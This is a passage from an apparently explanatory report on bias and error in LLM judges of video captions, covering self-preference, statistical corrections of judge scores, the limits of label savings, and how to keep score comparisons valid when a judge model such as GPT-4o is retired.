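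The judge's errors matter less if their rates are the same for every captioner, because unequal rates can reverse the ranking. If a judge passes 30% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones, a captioner with 80% true claims scores 0.95 × 80% + 0.30 × 20%, or 82%, and one with 70% true claims scores 75.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5, but the order stays the same.

Estimating the judge's error rate separately for each captioner requires more labels, particularly of false claims. With 50 false claims per captioner, the 95% intervals in the example are about 37% to 63% for GPT-4o and 4% to 21% for the rival, so the difference is clear. If only 10% of a captioner's claims are false, finding 50 false ones requires labelling about 500 claims. The 16 false claims in the earlier example, split among five captioners, would be only about three each.

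The same limit applies to Luo and colleagues' check. They tested ten captioners, including GPT-4o, but reported only one overall figure for the judge's agreement with people. If the 200 captions were spread evenly, 20 were by GPT-4o, and at the overall rate about five of those were wrong. On the captioning task, GPT-4o scored 72.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 74.3%. This ranking shows no sign of strong self-preference, but 20 captions are too few to rule out a bias of a few points.

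GPT-4o may pass more of its own false claims because they are subtler than the rival's and so harder for any judge to catch. An unrelated judge can label the same claims to check this. If it also passes about half of GPT-4o's false claims and a tenth of the rival's, difficulty is the more likely cause. If it catches most of both, GPT-4o is probably either favoring its own captions or repeating as a judge the mistakes it made when it wrote them.

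## Reducing the bias and correcting the scores

Researchers can change a study's design to reduce the judge's bias, or they can estimate the bias from human labels and remove it from the scores. Design changes usually cost less, but they don't show how much bias is left.

### References that people wrote

If a person wrote the reference, a captioner trained on GPT-4o's captions gains no advantage from leaving out the same events as GPT-4o. *ARGUS*, by Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, uses human-written references for its benchmark of 500 videos. GPT-4o compares the candidate caption with the reference and classifies each candidate sentence as supported, contradicted or neither. Each unsupported sentence adds one point to the penalty, and each pair of actions in the wrong order adds 0.1. The hallucination cost is the total penalty divided by the worst possible total. Swapping the two captions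 and repeating the process gives the omission cost.

GPT-4o was also one of the 23 captioners tested, and it did not rank itself first. Its hallucination cost was about 44%, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rawal and colleagues repeated the scoring on 50 of the clips with four other judges, whose rankings of the captioners correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92 to 0.97. In a separate study, people agreed with the automatic judgements 91% of the time.

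The weak point in ARGUS is the source of its references. Rawal and colleagues annotated 40 of the videos themselves. For the other 460 or so, they used existing captions and cited AuroraCap, the work by Chai and colleagues that introduced VDC. If these are VDC's detailed captions, as their length suggests (the average in ARGUS is 477 words), then GPT-4o drafted most of the "human" references and people corrected them. GPT-4o would then be judging captions, including its own, against references it had drafted. Using four other judges doesn't rule out an advantage for GPT-4o's captions, because those judges used the same references. The source of the captions needs to be confirmed before ARGUS is used as a remedy for circularity.

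As with AutoDQ, the scoring also penalizes true details that the reference leaves out.

Wang and colleagues gave models a smaller role in producing the reference captions for AVSCap, their benchmark for captions that cover both sound and picture. Gemini 3 Flash only chose where to cut the videos. Annotators then described each segment, and a second group checked the merged captions for omissions and invented details.

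One person's description still misses some events. If each annotator records 70% of a clip's events, and their omissions are independent, two descriptions cover 91% and three cover 97%. The real gain will be smaller because people tend to notice the same events. In Tong and colleagues' results for short clips, using nine references instead of one raised GPT-4o's agreement with people only slightly. The gain could be larger for long captions, which have far more details to miss, but each extra description of a long clip takes a lot of work.

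### A judge from another family

Changing the judge is the easiest remedy, but it works only if the new judge is unrelated to the captioner and the models used to train it. Wang and colleagues' study shows how hard this is to arrange. They used GPT-5 for the training reward and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the test judge, so the captioner could not simply learn the test judge's mistakes. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is related to the captioner's teacher, Gemini 3 Flash.

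GPT-5 was also still used both to train and to test the captioner AVSCap-7B. In training, it judged whether captions covered "synergy" events, which connect a sound with something on screen. For the test, it wrote the list of such events. AVSCap-7B mentioned 57.7% of them, compared with 48.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, though it scored 10 points lower on speech. Training for synergy probably helped, but some of the lead may come from learning which events GPT-5 labels as synergy.

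Chandra and colleagues separated caption writing from judging more cleanly in their benchmark for descriptions of speaking style. A Mistral model wrote the training captions, and a Llama model wrote the evaluation captions. A Qwen model, a Gemma model and GPT-OSS-20B judged accuracy. None of the three judges has the same developer as either caption writer, though the Qwen judge scored two Qwen captioners.

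### A panel of judges

Chandra and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges, each run three times. Averaging dilutes a bias that only one judge has. If GPT-4o overrates its own captions by 10 points and has a fifth of the weight in a panel whose other judges are unbiased, the panel overrates those captions by 2 points.

Koyama and colleagues tested a panel called Pomms on one-sentence image captions. They added judges one at a time and fitted the weights to human ratings from Nebula, a collection of rated captions. The table shows their self-preference measure, which compares a judge's opinion of captions with other judges' opinions, and agreement with people (Kendall's tau-b, multiplied by 100) on Nebula and on a second collection:

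| Judges | Self-preference | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| + InternVL2.5 | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| + Eagle2 | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| + LLaVA-OneVision | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

Koyama and colleagues chose the five-model panel because its self-preference score of 0.15 was the closest to zero. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on Nebula, which also supplied the ratings for fitting the weights, but its agreement was 2.5 points lower than GPT-4o's on Flickr8k-Expert. The three-model panel agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o did on both collections and had less than half of GPT-4o's self-preference score, so it would be the better choice for many studies. A two-model panel was worse than GPT-4o alone because InternVL2.5 has the strongest self-preference of all the models tested.

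The drop to 0.15 probably overstates the benefit of using a panel. The measure uses the other judges as its standard of quality, so an average of several judges will be close to that standard. The measure also can't detect a preference that the panel's members share, and the panel of five includes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which favour each other's captions.

Shared mistakes also make a panel of judges less useful. If three judges each get 20% of claims wrong independently, a majority vote gets only about 10% wrong, but if they all make the same mistakes, the vote still gets 20% wrong. The panel members should therefore differ in more than their developer, and at least one should receive more frames than the rest.

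### Rewriting captions and asking narrower questions

If a judge favours familiar wording, rewriting all the captions in one style should reduce its bias. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found that this worked for text answers. In addition to the Llama results described earlier, they reported a test in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote answers by two Qwen models in a humorous style. The smaller model's bias fell from 8.4 points to 5.9, and the larger model's fell from 2.0 to 1.2.

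Rewriting is supposed to preserve the content, which is harder to check for captions. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared numerical representations of the texts before and after rewriting and found that they largely overlapped. A caption in which "left" has become "right" would probably pass such a check. A study that rewrites captions should use a model unrelated to the captioners and the judge, and have people compare a sample of the originals with the rewritten versions. It also has to rewrite every caption, since rewriting only GPT-4o's would leave the other models' captions sounding more natural.

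Narrower questions should also reduce self-preference, judging by the maths questions in Li and colleagues' experiments. None of the studies covered here measured the reduction by scoring the same captions with narrow questions and with an overall score. Narrow questions don't help when the judge makes the same factual mistake as the captioner.

### Correcting the pass rate

The share of claims that a judge passes isn't the share that are true, just as the share of people who test positive on an imperfect screening test isn't the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The correction requires two figures from a sample that people have labelled: sensitivity, the share of true claims that the judge passes, and specificity, the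 share of false claims that it rejects.

The judge passes most true claims and, by mistake, some false ones:

pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In a hypothetical study, GPT-4o judges 5,000 claims from each of two captioners, A and B. It passes 82% of A's claims and 78% of B's. Its sensitivity for A is 0.97 but its specificity is only 0.60, perhaps because A was trained on GPT-4o's output. For B, sensitivity is 0.93 and specificity is 0.80.

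- A: (0.82 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.42/0.57 = 74%
- B: (0.78 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.58/0.73 = 79%

A leads by 4 points before the correction and trails by almost 6 after it.

The correction works here because it uses separate error rates for each captioner. Labeling one mixed sample and using the same rates for both, about 0.95 and 0.69, would be cheaper, but A would then get 80% and B 73%. A would still wrongly rank above B, and the gap would grow from 4 points to 6. Shared rates always have this effect when the judge is better than chance but imperfect, because the formula keeps the original order and divides every gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is then less than 1.

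Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

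Correcting all captioners' scores with the same judge error rates isn't safe just because a test finds no significant difference between their individual rates. In Fiedler's results for maths questions, the two models were practically equal and the test found no significant difference in how well the judge assessed them. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

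Lee and colleagues defend reusing labels on the assumption that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Self-preference violates that assumption, so any study where self-preference is a concern should label each captioner's claims separately.

### How uncertain the corrected scores are

The judge's 5,000 verdicts per captioner make the raw scores look precise. A's 4-point lead has a margin of only ±1.6 points, even though it is in the wrong direction. The corrected scores depend on far fewer observations. If people label 200 claims from each captioner, only about 52 of A's are false, and the judge's specificity on A's captions is estimated from those 52. With Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the margins are about ±7 points for A, ±6 for B and ±9 for the difference between them. B's 6-point lead is then the best estimate, but confirming it would take roughly 600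 labels per captioner, and more if errors cluster within captions.

Intervals from real data are similarly wide. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six chatbots from GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts and corrected the estimates using people's votes on a tenth of the comparisons. The correction removed most of the bias, and the intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide from end to end.

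Lee and colleagues also suggest balancing the labels between true and false items to shorten the interval. For A, their rule gives about 89 false and 111 true claims, which would reduce the margin from ±7.3 to ±6.5. But people don't know which claims are false before labelling them. At A's error rate, they would have to label about 340 claims to find 89 false ones, so they might as well use all 340.

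*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the score by constrained maximum likelihood, with the judge's error rates built into the calculation. An extension lets those rates vary between kinds of output. This could suit captions, where a judge may be reliable on objects but not on motion.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more directly. It takes the judge's average over all the claims and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a random labelled sample:

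estimate = judge's average on everything + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

True counts as 1 and false as 0. Of the 200 labelled claims from captioner A, people call 148 true. GPT-4o passes 21 false claims and rejects 4 true ones, so the average difference between the human labels and GPT-4o's is (4 − 21)/200, or −8.5 points. Adding this to GPT-4o's score of 82% gives a corrected estimate of 73.5%.

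Most of the margin of error comes from how much the differences vary within the sample of 200, and the 5,000 verdicts add only a tiny amount. The variance of the differences is 0.118, so the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/5,000 + 0.118/200) = 0.025. The 95% interval is 73.5% ± 4.9 points, or about 69% to 78%. The 200 human labels alone would give 74% ± 6.1 points.

For B, GPT-4o wrongly passes 8 claims and wrongly rejects 11, so its estimate is 78 + 1.5 = 79.5%. These are the results of all the methods for the same invented data:

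| Method | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 82.0% | 78.0% | −4.0 ± 1.6 |
| Correction with shared error rates | 79.7% | 73.4% | −6.3 ± 2.6 |
| Correction with separate error rates | 73.7% | 79.5% | 5.8 ± 9.3 |
| Human labels alone | 74.0% | 79.5% | 5.5 ± 8.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73.5% | 79.5% | 6.0 ± 6.6 |

The two methods with the narrowest margins of error are wrong. Prediction-powered inference is the best of the rest, but even its interval barely includes zero. The correction with separate error rates is less precise than using the human labels alone.

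Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85. When both are 0.90, the correction does better if between 17% and 83% of the items are true. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

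They still prefer the correction to prediction-powered inference, because it stays valid when the labelled sample has a different share of true items than the full set. This helps someone who reuses old labels or deliberately collects extra errors. If people label a random sample of each captioner's claims, they don't need that protection, and prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

Fiedler's comparisons support this. On the maths questions, a weighted version of prediction-powered inference estimated the difference at −0.9 points, with an interval of −8.4 to 5.9, when the true difference was 0.3. On biology, it got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval (5.9 to 23.7) missed the true value. No method in the comparison gives reliable estimates when the judge is nearly useless for one of the models.

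### How many human labels a judge can save

In the invented study, the 200 labels plus GPT-4o's verdicts on A were worth about 310 labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how large this saving can get. For yes-or-no judgements and a random labelled sample, they proved that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than

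1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. More verdicts from the judge don't raise this ceiling. For captioner A, ρ² is about 0.43, so 200 labels can never be worth more than about 350.

They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then at best double the value of the labels. In a captioning study, this means the judge makes at least as many mistakes about claims as the captioner makes in writing them. Counting the judge's mistakes is then about as much work as counting the captioner's.

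This happens with good captioners. In the first example in the previous section, the share of true claims and GPT-4o's agreement with people were both 92%, but ρ² was only 0.10. Adding the judge's verdicts to 200 human labels therefore gives at most the precision of 222 labels alone. Adding them at full weight would make the interval slightly wider than using the labels alone. The weighted version avoids this by giving a weak judge's verdicts less weight.

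High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of the items for every model, its raw scores can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, the order of two models is certain only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement that threshold is 20 percentage points, and captioners at the top of a leaderboard usually differ by far less.

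In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the saving was usually well below a factor of two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the saving came close to two for some models but never reached it.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than the task itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the captioner, the limit rises from two to four. This may be realistic for some captioning questions, since checking whether a caption mentions a red car is easier than deciding what to mention in a busy street. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers also helped in the MMLU experiments. For one model a little weaker than the judge, it raised the saving slightly above two. Splitting the items into groups before sampling rarely increased the saving much further.

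Lee and colleagues' result for AlpacaEval is more encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the limit. It shows that a corrected judge can outperform the same number of human labels, but not that it can replace most of them. A captioning group should plan on saving perhaps a third of its human labels with a decent judge, and half with a very good one.

### What a paper should disclose

Fiedler ends with a checklist for any evaluation that uses a model as a judge. For video captions, the paper also needs to cover the roles of the models and the frames they received. A reader should be able to find:

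- the exact snapshot of every model in each of the six roles, including the models behind any existing dataset
- who wrote the references and, if people corrected a model's draft, how much of it they changed
- the prompts, and the number of frames that the captioners and the judge received
- the judge's raw scores next to any corrected ones, and the name of the correction
- how many claims people labelled for each captioner, how the researchers chose them, and whether the annotators watched the video
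- sensitivity and specificity for each captioner, with intervals
- an interval for the difference between captioners, with a note on which sources of variation it includes (the choice of clips, the human labels, repeated runs of the judge)

The last item is needed even when each captioner's score has its own interval. Captioners usually describe the same clips, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and a paired calculation will often give a narrower interval for the difference. If the judge's error rates are high or differ greatly between captioners, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the method with the most favourable result.

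### Choosing remedies by budget

The times below assume two captioners, two annotators per claim and a minute per claim. The margins use the error rates from the invented study.

| Human time | What to do | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| None | Use judges unrelated to the captioners and their teachers, narrow questions and existing human-written references. Report each judge separately. | A ranking where all judges agree by a wide margin, but no accuracy figures |
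| About 13 hours | Label 200 random claims per captioner and use prediction-powered inference. | Differences in accuracy of about 7 points or more |
| About 40 hours | Label 600 claims per captioner. | Differences of about 4 points or more |
| 150 hours or more | Also have people write new references for a few hundred clips. | A measure of omissions that doesn't depend on a model's draft |

The method in the last row is expensive, but labelling claims can't replace it. People who check a caption's claims find only what is false in it, so a caption with three safe sentences may get a perfect score. To measure omissions, someone has to watch the video and write down what a good caption should mention.

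## Replacing GPT-4o as judge without breaking comparisons

OpenAI has offered three dated snapshots of GPT-4o through its API. It emailed customers that the May 2024 snapshot would shut down on 23 October 2026, according to a copy on its developer forum titled *Deprecation notice*. The August and November 2024 snapshots shut down on 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's page of upcoming shutdowns. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down the same day. OpenAI announced the January date only three months ahead, although it promises on the same page to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterwards, but most research groups will probably lose access to the model.

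Once GPT-4o is shut down, it can't score new captioners. Its old scores will remain in published tables, but scores from another judge shouldn't be compared with them, because a difference could come from the captions or from the judge. Anyone who wants to use GPT-4o's captions as a baseline on new videos also has to collect them before the shutdown.

### PercepCap's change of judge

In PercepCap, from July 2026, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score captions on the benchmarks DREAM-1K and CaReBench. They explain that the original judges' APIs were no longer available, and that CaReBench had shown that the choice of judge doesn't affect the validity of the comparison.

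The first explanation is puzzling because OpenAI's email listed DREAM-1K's judge, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, for shutdown in October, three months after PercepCap appeared. Xu and colleagues may have lost access earlier for some other reason. CaReBench's leaderboard names the December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 as its judge. The weights of that model are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it even after the company's API stops offering it.

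The second explanation has weak support. The March 2025 version of *CaReBench* uses DeepSeek-V3 as its only judge, so it has no comparison between judges. A later version appeared at ICLR 2026, but Xu and colleagues don't say which experiment they mean. In an automated summary of that later version, Qwen2.5-VL 7B has an F1 of 31.1 for events under DeepSeek-V3, almost the same as its 30.9 under GPT-4.1 in the PercepCap study. That is mildly reassuring, but one captioner isn't enough to tell whether the two judges would rank captioners in the same order.

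Xu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't depend on the claim, because GPT-4.1 judged all the captioners in their table. PercepCap scored 33.9 on DREAM-1K, and Qwen3-VL 8B, the model it builds on, scored 29.1. The gap might be larger or smaller with another judge.

GPT-3.5 produced the older DREAM-1K scores, so they still can't be compared with these. Xu and colleagues' table shares no captioners with the original DREAM-1K table, so nothing connects the two scales. Wang and colleagues' captioner Tarsier-7B is in the original table and is publicly available. Having GPT-4.1 score its captions would provide a first link, but this is possible only until 14 January.

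### How far scores move between versions

Even successive versions of one model can give very different scores. Zhang and colleagues, who built LLaVA-Hound, had three snapshots of GPT-3.5 mark the same seven systems' answers to questions about videos. The table shows the average accuracy of four of them over three collections:

| System | March 2023 judge | June 2023 judge | November 2023 judge |
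|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Hound after reward training | 82.0% | 70.8% | 77.6% |
| LLaVA-Hound before reward training | 74.8% | 62.7% | 67.8% |
| Video-LLaVA | 71.0% | 59.7% | 62.9% |
| Chat-UniVi | 68.4% | 56.4% | 58.5% |

All seven systems scored 10 to 12 points lower with the June judge than with the March one. Chat-UniVi had the lowest average under every judge. But if its developers had used the March judge and copied LLaVA-Hound's June score from another paper, Chat-UniVi would have seemed to beat the second-best system by almost 6 points.

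Between the June and November judges, Chat-UniVi gained 2 points and the reward-trained LLaVA-Hound gained 7, so adding a fixed number of points to every score wouldn't solve the problem. The ranking by average accuracy stayed the same under all three judges, but the ranking on one collection, MSR-VTT, changed. LLaVA-Hound before reward training came second there with the March and November judges but joint fifth with the June judge.

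Zhang and colleagues complain that many studies didn't name their judge's version. For their own main comparison, they chose the June snapshot because it came closest to reproducing Video-LLaVA's published scores. Naming a version doesn't always make scores comparable, though. For a similar test of question answering, Wang and colleagues say they used the same snapshot as earlier work, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and they copied the rival systems' scores from the original papers. But the Video-LLaVA paper first appeared in November 2023, before that snapshot existed, so their table probably mixes scores from different judges.

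Newer models also change between versions. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. In all five comparisons between an older and a newer version, the newer one was harsher or more lenient by more than chance would explain. The largest shift was 133 points. Calibrating the judges on essays that people had marked removed the overall shift, but not the judges' disagreements about individual essays.

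A change in the average is the easiest kind to repair. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested upgrades of three open-weight models on machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change:

| What changes | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Scores rise or fall together, and the order stays the same | Convert the old scores |
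| Order | Items trade places by more than random variation explains | Rescore everything with the new judge |
| Resolution | Nearly all items get the same score | Don't use the new judge in this setup |

Mistral Small 3.2 had the third problem. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific reasons for each. Rewording the prompt made the scores vary somewhat more, and the model did not have this problem when it scored code reviews. A judge that works well on other tasks can therefore fail on captions, or with a particular prompt.

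The upgrade from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 was the mildest of the three. Zhang and Yang classify it as mainly a change of level, with the newer judge more lenient, but 37% of the proposals in the top 30% still changed, compared with 59% for Mistral. Some of this turnover may be random variation between runs. Still, a group that trains on only the best-scoring 30% of its captions should expect a new judge to select a noticeably different set.

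### Building a bridge between judges

The solution is to have both judges score the same captions:

1. Save every caption, along with the reference, the frames sent to the judge, the prompt and the judge's full output. Saved GPT-4o scores remain useful after the shutdown, because the new judge can still score the same captions.
2. Choose captioners that range from weak to strong. Include GPT-4o, at least one captioner trained on its output and several unrelated ones.
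3. Run both judges with the same prompt, frames and settings. Run each judge twice on part of the set to measure random variation.
4. Compare the average scores, the ranking and the number of ties. Calculate the change separately for each captioner.
5. Repeat the human check with the new judge. The existing labels still apply because the captions haven't changed, so people only need to label captions from new systems.
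6. Rescore the old systems with the new judge, and publish both sets of scores in separate columns.
7. Name the exact snapshot and publish the prompt. Keep the captions for the next replacement.

The prompt has to stay the same because it is part of the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a change of judge by switching to a smaller model and, separately, by giving the same model a stricter prompt. With the stricter prompt, a content filter prevented the judge from scoring 3 of 1,498 responses in one dataset. If one judge refuses to score a caption, the comparison should leave that caption out for both judges.

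Detecting that a judge has changed doesn't take many items, but measuring the change for each captioner takes more. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 judge calls can identify the kind of change, although they set their thresholds after seeing some of the results.

In this invented example, four captioners have described the same 300 clips, and GPT-4o has scored the captions from 0 to 100. A new judge scores them again, along with captions by a fifth system that GPT-4o never judged:

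| Captions by | GPT-4o as judge | New judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 69 | −9 |
| A captioner trained on GPT-4o's captions | 74 | 66 | −8 |
| Independent captioner A | 71 | 68 | −3 |
| Independent captioner B | 64 | 61 | −3 |
| New captioner | – | 70 | – |

The new captioner comes first out of five with the new judge, but it would come fourth if its developers added its score of 70 to the old column.

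The bridge can't give the new captioner a reliable score on the old scale, because the right correction depends on which captioners it resembles. The four known scores fell by an average of 5.75 points, and adding that back gives about 76 and second place. If the new captioner resembles the independent ones, the correction is 3 points, which gives 73 and third place. If it resembles GPT-4o, the correction is 9 points, which gives 79 and first place. The sound ranking is in the new judge's column, where the same judge scored all five captioners.

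The uneven changes are unlikely to be noise. If the change in a single caption's score has a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin for a captioner's average change over 300 clips is 1.96 × 15/√300, or about ±1.7 points, so −9 and −3 are clearly different. If the score difference between the new captioner and GPT-4o varies by a similar amount from clip to clip, the new captioner's 1-point lead is within the margin of error.

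GPT-4o may have favoured its own captions and its student's, or the new judge may undervalue them. The error rates for each captioner from the human check can show which.

### Which judge to use next

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and advises developers to run representative requests through the old and new models before switching. This general recommendation to customers isn't evidence that GPT-6 Luna scores captions as GPT-4o did. GPT-6 Luna may also favor captions from GPT models, so a judge from outside the GPT family should score the same bridging set.

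Recent captioning studies have no standard judge. These are examples from 2026, with OpenAI's shutdown dates where they apply:

| Study | Judge | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (PercepCap) | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on different benchmarks | Both GPT models until 14 January 2027 |
| Wang and colleagues (AVSCap) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with event lists by GPT-5 | GPT-5 until 11 December 2026 |
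| *Reinforcing Consistency in Video MLLMs with Structured Rewards* | GPT-4o mini | Until 14 January 2027 |
| Xu, Wu and Chang | GPT-5.1 | Until 1 April 2027 |
| Selvakumar and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Open weights |

GPT-5's shutdown has little effect on the AVSCap test because other groups can reuse the saved event lists. Repeating AVSCap's training is harder because GPT-5 also supplied part of the reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped build PercepCap's training data and then judged two of its tests, so GPT-4.1's scores are the more independent evidence.

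The main advantage of an open-weight judge is that researchers can keep it. VDC's judge, Llama-3.1-8B, is small enough to run on a single graphics card, so researchers can still give new captioners the same test as those from 2024. DeepSeek-V3 is also available but needs a large server. Researchers should save the software and settings along with the weights, because both can affect the output. Open weights don't make upgrading the judge any safer, as all three upgrades in Zhang and Yang's main test were between open models.

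Open models don't necessarily judge text worse than proprietary ones. Sunkavalli's 12 judges included three open models from Meta and Qwen, and all 12 correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B agreed most with people. Neither result concerns captions, but comparing a caption with a written reference is also a text task.

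A proprietary judge is easier to justify when it has to check the frames itself. In Lee, Park and Im's black-image test, Gemini 3 Pro's scores depended on the image far more than those of GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5.1. A better judge of images is worth using even if it is available for only a year or two.

For a benchmark with written references, an open-weight judge is the better default if it passes the human check. A stronger proprietary model can score the same captions as a second opinion, with its scores reported in a separate column. When that model shuts down, maintainers can still score new captioners with the open-weight judge. For a benchmark without references, the proprietary model may have to be the main judge, and the benchmark's maintainers should plan to link the old and new scores each time that model changes.
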